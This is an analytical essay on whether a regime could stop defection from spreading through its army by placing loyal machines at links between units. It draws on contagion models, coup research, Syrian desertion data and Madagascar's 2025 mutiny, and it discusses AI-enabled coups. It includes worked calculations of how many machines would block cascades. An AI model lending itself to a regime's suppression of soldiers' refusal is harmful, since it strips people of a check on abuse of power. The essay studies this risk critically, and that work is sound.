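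Suppose that four comrades influence a soldier by 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and that his threshold is 1.5. The strongest two total 1.4, so no pair can move him, but the strongest three total 1.6 and can. If a machine replaces the comrade with an influence of 0.9, the remaining three total only 0.8, and no group of them can move him. But the condition has to hold for every soldier, and a machine that protects this one may not protect another.

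In the line of units, withstanding every possible pair of defectors would take 18 machines in each unit of 20. A soldier defects once two contacts have defected, so some pair could make any soldier with two human contacts defect. Each soldier could therefore have at most one human contact, which leaves two humans per unit. If soldiers needed five defecting contacts, withstanding every group of five would still take 15 machines per unit.

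Those who favor placement can reply that this is the wrong standard. Harris and Topaz count a cascade if even one more person joins, whereas a firebreak is meant to let some people defect and keep the rest from following. The two standards differ greatly in what they require. The table compares arrangements for a line of 100 units in which two ordinary members of a unit in the middle defect.

| Machines in each unit | Machines in the whole line | Human defectors |
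|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Position 1 | 100 | 20 of 1,900 |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 200 | 18 of 1,800 |
| 18, leaving two ordinary members | 1,800 | 2 of 200 |

Containing the mutiny takes 100 or 200 machines, while preventing anyone from following the first two mutineers takes 1,800. With machines in positions 1 and 2 of every unit, no unit falls unless at least two of its own members start, so bringing down the whole line would take 200 starters instead of two. This is probably the best answer to the demand for coverage. It assumes that the regime can withstand losing whole units and that there are no friendships between units that it doesn't know about.

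Harris and Topaz also allow for protective influences, where one person's misconduct makes a colleague less likely to follow, for instance because it brings punishment or closer oversight. These do not improve the guarantee, because the most dangerous starting group contains no such people. If a hated officer's defection would discourage his men from following, that helps only when he is among the first to defect. Protective influences do reduce the risk from starting groups that form at random.

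Cutting influence everywhere instead has a drawback. Harris and Topaz suppose that an institution works only if a few colleagues can direct any member, and that the same influence can also lead him astray. If any two colleagues assigned to direct a soldier must have a combined influence of at least 0.8 on him, at least one of them has an influence of 0.4 or more. A soldier with a threshold of 0.6 can then be safe from any one defector but never from every pair, however the institution arranges its ties. They point out that the conflict disappears if coordination and misconduct spread through separate channels. Supporters of placement could use this point, since an automated dispatcher could carry orders without setting an example of refusal.

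Separating groups can also make an outbreak more likely to grow where it starts. In a simplified model of two large groups, Harris and Topaz give each group a number, and a group whose number is above 1 would unravel on its own after a tiny disturbance. In their example the numbers are 1.3 and 0.6. When the groups influence each other as much as they influence themselves, the average, 0.95, applies and small outbreaks die out. Once more than about 65 per cent of each group's influence stays inside it, small outbreaks grow. A firebreak round a disaffected unit could therefore remove the contacts that were keeping it steady, though if the separation is complete, only that unit is lost.

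The condition identifies which members are exposed and by how much, so an institution can also use it to direct repairs. Harris and Topaz prove that standard methods can find the cheapest mix of weaker influences and lower background pressure. But replacing a person with a machine is an all-or-nothing change, and they suspect that finding the cheapest set of such changes under a fixed budget may be intractable in general. They also consider estimating thresholds and influences from real data the main obstacle to using any of their results.

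### Acting too late

A regime might need fewer machines if it waited to see where a mutiny starts. *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the harm done by waiting in a model of epidemics. People in the model meet in pairs and threes that keep dissolving and re-forming. In a pair, an infected person can infect the other. In a group of three, a healthy member can also catch the disease from the other two together, but only if both have it. At a chosen moment, a share of the population becomes immune.

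When Han and colleagues immunised people at random, the final level of infection fell gradually as the immune share rose, then dropped abruptly to zero past a critical share. Immunising slightly fewer people left a lasting epidemic. The critical share was higher when more people were already infected. With 33 per cent immune, the disease died out if few people had it at the time of immunisation and became permanent if many did. Immunising later required a larger share and, even when that share was reached, took longer to end the epidemic.

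If defection behaved like this, a small number of machines that could stop a mutiny on its first day might do almost nothing a week later. The same model also supports careful placement, because choosing whom to immunise reduced the critical share considerably. The best method, which picked those who would add most to the next round of infections, needed the smallest share in every comparison. Han and colleagues also devised methods for unmapped networks, in which randomly chosen people record their contacts for a while and each nominates one of them. Among these methods, counting meetings in pairs worked better when infection was rare, but counting meetings in groups worked better once it was common. Machines positioned in quiet times may therefore be in the wrong places by the time a mutiny is well under way.

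It is hard to say how much of this applies to soldiers. Infected people in the model recover and can catch the disease again, and immunisation works on them as well as on the healthy. A deserter seldom returns, and installing a machine does not bring him back. In the line of units, delay lets more soldiers defect but does not increase the number of machines needed. Defection spreads in at most two directions, and a machine ahead of it on each side will stop it whether three units have defected or thirty. In Han and colleagues' model, nobody stays ahead of the infection for long, because everyone keeps meeting new people. Transfers, leave and joint operations would make an army more like their model, and fixed garrisons would make it more like the line.

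### Work that a barrier does not do

A firebreak keeps a mutiny from spreading but does not guard the buildings that the mutineers had been guarding, whereas a fully automated force would. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators depend on other people, since armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers. Any of these people may refuse, which spreads power through society. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do all their jobs, the leader would no longer need anyone's consent, and strikes and civil disobedience could lose their force. Such a leader could even replace the supporters who had helped him.

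On this view, a population is safer when a regime depends on the work of more people. Each job that a machine takes over removes one person who could refuse, wherever the job sits in the network. Forethought is considering AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which it said in April 2025 were far beyond the systems of the time. Its argument concerns the end of the process and gives little guidance on how dangerous a force would be if a tenth or a third of it were automated.

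The line of units shows why numbers might still matter at that stage. Suppose machines fill both front positions in all 100 units, so no cascade can pass between units, and some soldiers refuse an order to shoot whatever anyone else does. Each unit has 18 humans and falls if two of them refuse. About one unit falls if 1 per cent of soldiers refuse in this way, about 23 if 5 per cent do, and about 55 if 10 per cent do. In the last case, the regime keeps only about half of its force, counting the machines, even though the firebreaks have stopped every cascade between units. If every soldier refused, it would have only 200 machines for 2,000 positions. Without firebreaks, however, 1 per cent of soldiers refusing would almost certainly have been enough to bring down the whole line.

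Placement helps a regime most when few soldiers would refuse orders on their own but many would follow others who refused. A regime whose orders horrify a large part of its troops gains much less from placement and would need roughly as many machines as the work requires.

Defenders of placement can still question how many loyal troops a regime needs. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could stop the rest of the forces from intervening. If a few battalions are enough, firebreaks don't have to keep the whole force working, only stop most units from joining the other side while a small, reliable part acts. But Forethought is describing seizures of power, which may take a night and a handful of buildings. Suppressing protests in many cities for weeks takes far more people, and any soldiers who have changed sides still have their weapons.

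## The argument that public signals make placement irrelevant

On the third view, many soldiers in a shaky force already want to refuse orders and are waiting until they expect enough others to do the same. A single public signal, such as a broadcast, can change that expectation everywhere at once. A machine at a bridge cannot stop the signal, which does not have to cross the bridge.

Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if others do. Michael Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, contrasts it with a free-rider problem, in which each person would rather leave the work to others, whether or not the others do it. Overcoming free-riding means changing what people want, for instance by punishing shirkers, whereas a coordination problem can be solved just by changing what people expect of one another. Chwe counts rebellion as a coordination problem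 because joining is safer when more people take part.

He gives an example of a government avoiding a public signal. Egypt kept the price of a loaf constant for nearly thirty years, and when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. The government then gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could tell that their own loaf had changed, but they did not know how many others had noticed.

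### The square and the triangle

*Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) models people who first tell their contacts how many participants they would need before they would join, then all decide at once. Each person also knows which of his contacts talk to one another, and he acts only if he is certain that enough others will. The threshold includes the person himself, so a soldier with a threshold of three needs two companions.

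Suppose four soldiers, A, B, C and D, each have a threshold of three. In the square, A and C each talk to B and D, but A and C never talk to each other, and neither do B and D. A knows that he, B and D are all willing, which makes three. But B's other contact is C, and A doesn't know whether C would ever defect. If C would not, B would know of only one willing companion, A, and would stay. The same is true of D, so A cannot count on either of them and stays too. The others reason the same way, so nobody defects, even though all four are willing and each knows of enough willing people.

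If the tie between A and D is replaced with one between A and C, there are still four ties, but A, B and C all know one another, and D knows only C. A knows that B and C are willing, and that each of them knows the other is willing. A, B and C defect together. D, who knows of only one willing companion, stays.

The triangle succeeds because its members have common knowledge that they are willing. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The square would also succeed if its four soldiers met in one room and each said he was willing. Unlike such a meeting, a broadcast does not reveal what each listener wants. It makes only its own content common knowledge, though it may let soldiers guess how others now feel.

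Thomas (2014) reports experimental evidence that people treat common knowledge differently from other knowledge. Participants could attempt a risky joint action with a partner, and more did so when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger had told both or when each had learned the payoffs separately. The experiment supports the part of the argument about expectations, though participants risked no penalty as severe as a court martial.

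Chwe's model also poses a problem for the line of units, where each soldier needs only two defecting contacts to defect. If those soldiers told one another how willing they were to defect, as people in Chwe's model do, every unit would defect at once, without a neighboring unit having to defect first. The firebreak therefore protects a force only if its soldiers hide their willingness until someone has acted, which is plausible where informers are common but less so among friends.

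Defection can spread even if soldiers only partly trust one another. When the unit in front has defected, a machine at position 1 leaves 18 soldiers each one defector short of the number they need to join, so if any two of them agree to defect together, the rest follow. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) describes work by Reich on groups that can coordinate among themselves, where resistance depends on the cohesion of sets of groups rather than sets of individuals. Morris's condition, which checks soldiers one at a time, can therefore overstate how safe a unit is.

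Soldiers who want more companions than their own unit contains need ties to other units. Chwe shows that when everyone has the same threshold, people can act after *t* rounds of talk if they belong to a group of the required size whose members are all within *t* ties of one another. If each soldier in the line needs 29 companions, any two neighbouring units form such a group after three rounds of talk, and the whole line defects. One machine at the front of each unit does not prevent this, because number 2 still passes on who is willing. Two machines at the front of each unit prevent it if they pass nothing on.

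Which ties matter also depends on how many companions people want. In Chwe's simulations, ties among close neighbours did better when thresholds were low, and scattered ties did better when thresholds were high. Chwe also concludes that the simpler bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is, because they assume that communication never goes both ways. In the earlier example, nobody defected because each of the ten soldiers needed one other to go first, but all ten would defect if they could tell one another this.

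*Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) points out that Chwe's common knowledge forms only in groups whose members all know one another, and that large groups of this kind are rare in many networks. It proposes a looser condition, "factional belief", which lets part of a population coordinate without such a group. If soldiers can coordinate this way, cutting a few ties between them would do even less to prevent defection.

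### Making a coup look finished

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups are a matter of coordination, in which officers try to join whichever side they think the other officers will join. Other accounts treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws a good deal on Chwe's work.

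Plotters therefore try to make success look already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they are in control and the army is with them. Speeches about the justice of their cause are mostly a waste of time. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that plotters claim control early to create "self-fulfilling expectations". Unit commanders who believe the claim support the plotters and suppress opposition, which puts the plotters in control.

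His evidence includes a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He examined in detail seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and the Soviet attempt of August 1991. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the likely winner out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers.

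Singh also found that success depended heavily on the plotters' rank. According to his figures, given in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July 2016*, almost 70 per cent of attempts from the top ranks succeeded, against just over 40 per cent from the middle and under 30 per cent from the bottom. Singh argues that generals can more easily control information and convince others that the matter is settled. But Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book, objects that high rank may bring more force, and that the statistics rest on only two factors, rank and the outcomes of past coups.

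The Soviet case is harder to explain by force. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account, in which the plotters had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit generals whose troops were leaving them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, so they cancelled the attack on parliament and gave up.

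The failed 1967 coup in Ghana fits Singh's argument less well. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that the plotters gained control of the messaging and came close to winning, until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. She thinks this shows loyalty prevailing over coordination. It is also unclear how far any of the cases apply to soldiers sent against protesters, since an officer in a coup chooses between two leaderships that both claim to command him, often within hours, while a soldier told to fire on a crowd may have no rival command to join.

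### A broadcast in the line of units

The line of units gives a rough idea of how strong a public signal must be to defeat a firebreak. Suppose everyone in the line hears a broadcast, and each soldier counts it as one defecting contact. Nobody defects on the broadcast alone, since each soldier needs two. But when unit 1 defects and a machine fills position 1 of unit 2, number 2 defects as before. The 18 others then have two signals, number 2's defection and the broadcast, so they defect as well and the cascade reaches unit 3.

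A soldier who has heard the broadcast needs only one more example to defect, so defection changes from a complex contagion to a simple one and spreads as news does. Stopping it now takes two machines, both at the same end of the unit. If they fill positions 1 and 2, nobody in unit 2 has a contact who has defected. If they fill positions 19 and 20, unit 2 falls but unit 3 stays. One machine at each end fails, because the soldier left at the near end brings down the unit and the soldier left at the far end carries the defection onward.

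If the broadcast counts as two defecting contacts, it gives every soldier all the reassurance he needs, so all the humans defect and only the machines remain, wherever they are placed. On wider bridges, the machines lose their effect more gradually as the broadcast gets stronger. With five people on each side and a threshold of four, stopping defection from crossing the bridge takes two machines without a broadcast, and one more for each defecting contact the broadcast is worth. Once the broadcast is worth four, it meets the threshold by itself and no placement works.

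A broadcast that influences each person as much as one refusing contact makes units easier to bring down, even when machines block the links between them. When machines fill both front positions in all 100 units, a unit still falls once two of its 18 humans refuse regardless of what the others do. With the broadcast, one such refusal is enough.

| Share of soldiers who refuse whatever others do | Units that fall without a broadcast | Units that fall with a broadcast worth one contact |
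|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 1 of 100 | About 17 of 100 |
| 5 per cent | About 23 of 100 | About 60 of 100 |
| 10 per cent | About 55 of 100 | About 85 of 100 |

The right-hand column also applies if these soldiers would normally wait for two others but count the broadcast as two contacts. The signal therefore doesn't have to fully convince everyone. If it fully convinces one soldier in twenty and half convinces the rest, about 60 units fall without defection spreading across any bridge.

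### Whether soldiers believe the signal

Defenders of placement can reply that a broadcast's effect depends on whether soldiers believe it. Orbach gives the example of the plot against Hitler of 20 July 1944. Early that afternoon, the plotters influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. After Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters of the plot began to desert it. The plotters went on claiming universal support, but they were no longer credible.

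In Turkey in 2016, plotters occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh would have recommended. President Erdoğan answered through an aide's phone, on a channel the plotters had not yet shut down, and crowds surrounded their tanks. Singh said in the WNYC interview that taking over the main broadcaster had been easier when governments had a monopoly. *Turkey* (2017) argues that the ruling party's control over conventional and social media also strengthened its ability to mobilise people. A public signal can therefore hold a force together as well as break it up.

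These cases show that a signal can fail, but not that machines at bridges would make it fail. The machines could do that only if soldiers' belief in a broadcast depended on people they know outside their own unit. That is possible, since people often discuss alarming news with those they trust before acting on it.

Suppose a soldier ignores the broadcast until someone who has spoken to a defector confirms it, and then counts it as two contacts. If unit 2 has a machine only at position 1, the soldier at position 2 hears from unit 1 and tells everyone, so unit 2 defects. If machines hold both front positions, no confirmation arrives and unit 2 stays. Placement then works again, but it requires two machines per unit, and a single unknown friendship with someone in unit 1 would undo it. If soldiers need only discuss the broadcast among themselves, the machines at the bridges make no difference.

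### The order in which units defect

If placement matters, defection should spread through contacts between units. If unit 50 of the line defected, units 49 and 51 would follow, then 48 and 52, and so on. Units behind a firebreak would stay loyal even if they knew everything that had happened. If public signals drive defection instead, units with no ties to one another should defect at about the same time, soon after the signal. The most disaffected units would defect first, wherever they were stationed.

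A public signal and contacts can also work together. In a line without machines, if 1 per cent of soldiers refuse whatever others do and a broadcast counts as one contact, about 18 of the 100 units fall first, scattered along the line. The rest then fall as refusal spreads from the nearest fallen units. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe 2000) describes a similar order, from "initial adopters" to "followers" to "late adopters". Communication helps by telling each stage about the earlier ones and by creating common knowledge within each stage.

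The dates of defections alone cannot show which view is right. Distant units may defect on the same day because they all received the same unbearable order, and a friendship missing from every chart could lead a distant unit to defect early. A better test would compare equally disaffected units that heard the same broadcast at the same time. If those with trusted contacts in units that had already defected were quicker to defect than the rest, bridges would still matter after a public signal; if not, the signal would have made the bridges irrelevant.

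## Evidence on how defection has spread between units

No published study appears to have compared units in this way, so the evidence on how defection spreads between them comes from research done for other purposes. Political scientists have interviewed Syrian deserters, counted prisoners in hundreds of battles and reconstructed why particular officers disobeyed. In October 2025, an army unit in Madagascar publicly changed sides, and the president lost power within four days.

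### Syrian deserters and the people they trusted

Desertion and casualties cut the Syrian army's active force from 295,000 in spring 2011, when the uprising began, to 120,000 three years later, but the army did not break apart. Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler (2015), in *For Money or Liberty*, cite an estimate of up to 100,000 deserters by July 2014. They interviewed about 90 former members of the forces, most of whom had deserted between late 2011 and early 2013, and found that soldiers had left individually and that there had been no mutinies.

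One deserter told fifteen fellow soldiers, all Sunnis, what he was planning, and one of them joined him. The others said that it was too dangerous or that they expected to be discharged soon. Ohl and colleagues describe such experiences as typical. If each deserter brought out exactly one other, desertion would continue at a steady pace, which would fit gradual losses better than a collapse. However, a single account can't establish how many others each deserter typically brought out.

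Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl (2016) argue from their fieldwork on Syria that desertion is best understood as coordinated action between a soldier and the people he is close to, his "strong ties". Soldiers already had opinions about whether leaving was worth the risk, but their networks persuaded them to act. The content of a strong tie mattered more than its existence, and being able to interpret information mattered more than having it.

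Strong ties can fail to spread desertion. Interviews by Ohl and colleagues include the case of a Sunni deserter whose close friend supported the regime and belonged to the Alawi minority, which dominated the officer corps. The two trusted each other and often discussed politics. They remained friends after the Sunni soldier deserted, and he telephoned to offer condolences when his friend's brother died, but their closeness had not led the friend to desert.

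The Syrian evidence fits poorly with the line of units, where every contact counts the same and a soldier defects after seeing two others do so. It suggests that one trusted person might persuade a soldier to desert even when ten men who merely serve beside him might not. Desertion would then behave like a simple contagion that travels only along strong ties, and halving the number of ties between two units would hardly matter if the strong one survived. But most soldiers' strong ties within the army are probably to people in their own unit, in which case desertion would seldom spread between units even without an automated unit between them.

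Some soldiers left with help from people outside the army. One conscript telephoned a cousin in the rebel Free Syrian Army, who told him to go to Hama, where the rebels could help him. The conscript paid his officer 50,000 Syrian pounds to send him there instead of to Daraa. Another bribed an officer for five days' leave and deserted with the help of friends and contacts. A machine placed between two army units would not have cut off this outside help.

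Public announcements of defection did not make the army collapse either. Between June 2011 and March 2013, at least 70 high-ranking officers announced their defection, mostly on social media, and many observers expected the regime to fall quickly. Ohl and colleagues explain that most of these officers took no part in combat, so the army could fight on without them. Earlier defections could even discourage new ones. One colonel said that officers who wanted to leave decided to stay after seeing how hard life was for defectors abroad.

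These interviews included only people who had left the forces, which limits what they can show about influence, because soldiers who stayed may have had equally persuasive friends. *Going on the run* (Koehler 2018) also draws on interviews with Syrian deserters but explains desertion differently. Moral grievances built up during service, but fear for one's own safety was the more effective trigger. Opportunities created by the fighting and the presence of safe havens did not explain individual decisions. Fear and persuasion can work together, since a frightened soldier may still need a friend's encouragement. But two friends who face the same danger may also leave at the same time without either having persuaded the other.

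### Surrender from one battle to the next

Statistics on surrender cover far more soldiers than interviews can. In *Until the Bitter End*, Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) assembled data on 597 battles in 82 wars between states from 1939 to 2011. Each of their 1,720 observations is one army facing one opponent in one battle. They tested whether the number of soldiers who surrendered was related to earlier surrenders in the same war, either by the same army or by other armies fighting the same opponent.

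Lehmann and Zhukov found that when earlier surrenders by the same army were one standard deviation (a measure of how widely observations vary) higher, surrender in the current battle was 0.27 standard deviations higher, measured on a logarithmic scale. For earlier surrenders by other armies fighting the same opponent, the figure was 0.24. For an average summer battle fought by the Soviet army in the Second World War, their model predicts about 69,000 prisoners if no Soviet soldiers had recently been captured, and about 297,000 if 300,000 had been. The journal version, *Until the Bitter End* (2018), also concludes that mass surrender is unlikely without a recent precedent.

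The result for other armies is more relevant to firebreaks. Surrenders in an allied army predicted surrender almost as well as surrenders in a soldier's own army did, although soldiers of different countries seldom have close friends in one another's units. This suggests that news of what others had done was enough, without trusted contacts to confirm it. Lehmann and Zhukov attribute the slightly larger effect within an army to better information, which soldiers get through existing social networks, official channels and rumour.

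Lehmann and Zhukov's statistical model also fitted the data best when it gave old battles nearly as much weight as recent ones. If soldiers remember precedents for that long, exposure to defection may accumulate, as in the model by Harris and Topaz, and partly blocking the link between units may only delay a cascade. When they gave recent battles more weight, the effect of past surrender was smaller but remained.

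Earlier surrenders were followed by more surrenders when the opponent had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war, but had no discernible effect in the roughly 30 per cent of cases where it had not. Lehmann and Zhukov infer that soldiers are less likely to follow an example of surrender when they are unsure whether they would survive captivity. By the same reasoning, a regime that reliably shot defectors might prevent others from following them even if everyone knew about the defections.

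Surrender by senior officers also predicted surrender by ordinary troops in later battles. Lehmann and Zhukov suggest that soldiers take threats of punishment less seriously once commanders have given up. Commanders were more likely to surrender if other commanders, including those in other armies, had recently done so. A senior officer's surrender may therefore influence thousands of soldiers who have no contact with that officer's unit.

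Lehmann and Zhukov tested whether armies surrender repeatedly because they are losing, rather than because their soldiers imitate one another. They replaced past surrenders as a predictor with past deaths and injuries, and then with the ratio of enemy losses to an army's own. Neither predicted later surrender. They also controlled for lasting differences between armies and between wars, so the result does not simply reflect some armies being quicker to surrender than others.

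These tests leave some other explanations open. An army that is repeatedly surrounded can have many soldiers captured without first suffering unusually heavy casualties. Shortages of food or ammunition could also carry over from one battle to the next without showing up in the number of dead. Controlling for lasting differences between armies does not account for a collapse in the final months of a war.

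Surrender is also very different from refusing orders in a domestic crisis. A soldier who surrenders leaves his commanders' reach, but one who refuses to fire on a crowd may be standing next to the officer who will punish him. The data are too coarse to show surrender spreading between units, since a single observation can include hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Lehmann and Zhukov say they do not analyse how surrender begins within a battle. They provide good evidence that precedent matters, but they can't show whether cutting particular links between units would stop surrender from spreading.

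### Officers with loyalties elsewhere

An officer may also refuse an order without following anyone's example. In *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes*, Hundman and Parkinson (2019) studied one officer in the Chinese army during the Sino-French War of 1883–1885 and another in the Palestine Liberation Organization during the Lebanese Civil War. They used records, memoirs and interviews to trace how each came to disobey, and examined ten other cases in an appendix. All their main subjects were experienced commanders whom one would expect to obey.

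Hundman and Parkinson argue that officers sometimes disobey because they belong to several social networks at once. Besides his place in the chain of command, an officer may be a son, a friend, a man from a certain town or a commander who feels responsible for his troops. Disobedience becomes possible when an explicit order conflicts with one of these other roles. Hundman and Parkinson open with the German general Heinz Guderian, who asked Hitler in December 1941 for permission to withdraw from positions near Moscow. Hitler refused, and Guderian led a retreat anyway, which they attribute to his sense of obligation to his men.

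A machine between two units does not affect this kind of conflict, which arises within one person. Such a conflict can also lead a whole formation to defect without a cascade, because the officer's subordinates can follow him by obeying orders. In the line of units, this would be like losing all 20 soldiers at once.

A commander's refusal does not always spread. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops to Tiananmen Square. According to an account that Hundman and Parkinson quote, his refusal made the leadership more afraid of divisions in the army and prompted party elders to mobilise a huge number of troops.

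Hundman and Parkinson chose officers who had disobeyed, so their cases can't show how many others faced the same conflict and obeyed. They also leave out mutiny and other collective acts, except for the individual decision that starts them. They think researchers should treat individual disobedience separately from mass desertion or unit defection. If they are right, a theory of how defection spreads may explain little about where it starts.

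Harris and Topaz had police misconduct in mind when they devised their model, and influence between officers may be easier to measure for misconduct than for defection, since police departments can record complaints, partners and transfers. But even a clear finding that officers copy their colleagues' misconduct would be weak evidence about defection. An officer who imitates his partner's use of excessive force may expect colleagues to protect him and may be doing what his superiors want, whereas a defector turns against his superiors and can't count on colleagues until they have joined him. Mutiny is much closer to defection, but neither the data on prisoners nor the studies of officers measure how a mutiny spreads from one unit to another.

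### Madagascar in October 2025

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025 and turned into a campaign against President Andry Rajoelina. The army unit that changed sides was CAPSAT, which handles the army's personnel, administration, logistics and technical services. Press accounts give a fairly clear order of events but seldom time them more precisely than morning, afternoon or evening.

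On the morning of Saturday 11 October, Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT urged soldiers, gendarmes and police, in a video that spread widely on social media, to refuse to be paid for shooting their friends, brothers and sisters. That afternoon, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026), he and his men left their base in two armoured vehicles and opened the way to the Place du 13-Mai, a central square that gendarmes had been blocking.

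Dakaractu's *Des soldats malgaches rejoignent les milliers de manifestants à Antananarivo* reports that some of the police left when soldiers drove into the city, and the crowd could then reach the square. Randrianirina said that police had fired on his soldiers and killed one. Nobody knew that day how many soldiers had answered his appeal. In the evening, the new prime minister said the government was standing firm, and people could still hear gunfire in the city centre after dark.

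CAPSAT then claimed control of all the armed forces in another video. Citizen Digital's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* reports that neither other units nor the military command responded immediately. On Sunday 12 October the presidency denounced an attempt to seize power, and people heard shots on the road to CAPSAT's barracks. Rajoelina left the country the same day, according to French radio. By Monday, a new army chief chosen by CAPSAT had taken office. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) quotes the armed forces minister giving the new chief his blessing.

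Parliament removed Rajoelina on 14 October, and Randrianirina announced on national radio that the military had taken power. By then, The Financial Express' *Madagascar military takes power* (2025) referred to "widespread defections in the army". Randrianirina took the oath as president on 17 October.

The best-documented link between CAPSAT and other units is therefore public. The first video addressed all the security forces, and an automated unit placed between CAPSAT and another unit could not have stopped anyone with a phone from seeing it. But other units did not all respond at once, as they might have if each had only been waiting for a signal. Some police left their positions when CAPSAT's soldiers arrived in person. They may have been following the soldiers' example, obeying an order to withdraw or avoiding a fight with men in armoured vehicles. Other members of the security forces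 fired on the same soldiers.

The army chief was a second link between units. Once CAPSAT's candidate held that post, with the minister's approval, a unit could side with the mutineers by obeying orders. Firebreaks between units would not have stopped this, and an automated unit that obeyed whoever was army chief would also have been taking orders from the mutineers' choice.

There may also have been direct contacts. BusinessDay mentions reports that gendarmerie officials went to the CAPSAT camp for talks before gunfire broke out there, but says the details are unclear. Particle News' *Madagascar power struggle deepens as elite unit claims command*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, states that the gendarmerie apologised for excessive force and said it would take orders from one of its own commands. That would be an important step in the sequence, but one summary is weak evidence for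 it. None of these accounts shows whether friends in CAPSAT persuaded officers. A unit that manages personnel and supplies probably has contacts throughout the army, so such friendships seem likely.

CAPSAT's defection may also have influenced other soldiers more than most units' would have, because CAPSAT had backed the 2009 revolt that brought Rajoelina himself to power. That gave them reason to think its side would win. This fits Singh's view that officers join the side they expect others to join, though CAPSAT's armed presence on the streets may have influenced them too.

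The units had also experienced the crisis differently. allAfrica's *Madagascar*, a report on the gendarmerie's later review of its conduct, notes that gendarmes had often been on the front line at protests and that part of the public had come to see them as a force of repression. Gendarmes may have been slower to change sides because they feared what protesters would do to them. Someone who knew only the order of events could wrongly attribute the delay to a lack of contacts with CAPSAT.

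### Why contagion is hard to tell from a common cause

Units with ties to one another often defect together, but at least three processes can produce that pattern. One unit may influence the next. The units may have shared a grievance from the start, perhaps because soldiers tend to befriend people with similar views or because an army recruits whole units from one region. Or they may all be reacting to the same event, such as an order to shoot or news that the president has fled.

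Defection can appear to spread between neighbouring units even when no unit influences another. Suppose an army has the same number of units in a poor region, where each unit has a 40 per cent chance of defecting, and a rich region, where each has a 5 per cent chance. Each unit's decision is independent of the others. If we know that two units are from the same region, but not which region, and one has defected, the chance that the other has too is about 36 per cent. That is almost twice the chance if the first has stayed loyal, which is about 19 per cent.

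Controlling for wealth would solve the problem in that example, but researchers can control only for the grievances they know about and can measure. The kind of protest that units face may also be a common cause. *Disaggregating Defection* finds that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, vocal support for the opposition and withdrawal of support for the regime more likely, while desertion and switching sides are more likely during violent campaigns. Two garrisons that face the same campaign may therefore become disloyal in the same way without having heard of each other.

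The order of defections also does not show whether one unit's defection caused another's. If garrisons along a road defect one after another, each may have followed the last, or protests may have moved along the road and confronted each garrison in turn.

| What researchers might observe | If units influence one another | If a shared cause explains everything |
|---|---|---|
| Units with ties to one another defect together | Expected | Also expected |
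| Units defect one after another along a road | Expected | Expected if the cause travels along the road |
| Units that have not heard of earlier defections stay loyal, while similar units that have heard defect | Expected | Not expected |
| Among similar units, those that chance has given ties to defecting units defect sooner | Expected | Not expected |

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know who had served, trained or grown up with whom before the crisis began, since people may remember friendships differently afterwards. They would also need to know when each unit learned of earlier defections, what orders it received and what violence it had seen. They would need the same information about units that stayed loyal, which they cannot get from interviews with deserters.

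The most useful ties to study would be those that arose by chance. If an army assigns recruits to units in the order they enlist, two friends from the same village may end up in different units for reasons unrelated to their politics. Researchers could then compare units that happened to have friends in the first unit to defect with units that did not. To test the argument for placement, they would also have to count how many such friends each unit had, since removing only some of the ties between units helps only if one remaining friend is not enough to spread defection.

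Even perfect records might cover too few units. Suppose that 45 per cent of units with such friends defect, against 30 per cent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 times in 100 with 100 units in each group, and about 4 times in 10 with 20 units in each group. Records from a single crisis in a small army could therefore fail to show that defection spread through friendships between units, even if it did.

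## What happened when regimes isolated units and broke up garrisons

Who knows whom in an army is seldom random, and governments sometimes control it. They have housed soldiers apart from civilians, posted recruits far from home, kept units away from one another and broken up units they distrusted. These measures are the human precedent for a firebreak, but they test the idea poorly because governments usually isolate units they already have reason to distrust, and often punish some soldiers while giving others what they want.

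Each measure also leaves some ties in place, and may strengthen them.

| Measure | Ties it cuts | Ties it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|
| Barracks, or confinement to camp | Soldiers and civilians | Soldiers spend more time with one another |
| Posting recruits away from their region | Soldiers and their families and neighbours | Soldiers depend more on their unit |
| Stationing units apart, or stopping them from moving | One unit and another | Contacts within each unit |
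| Splitting up a suspect unit | Soldiers and their comrades | Old friends now serve in different units |

### Close camp in Papua New Guinea

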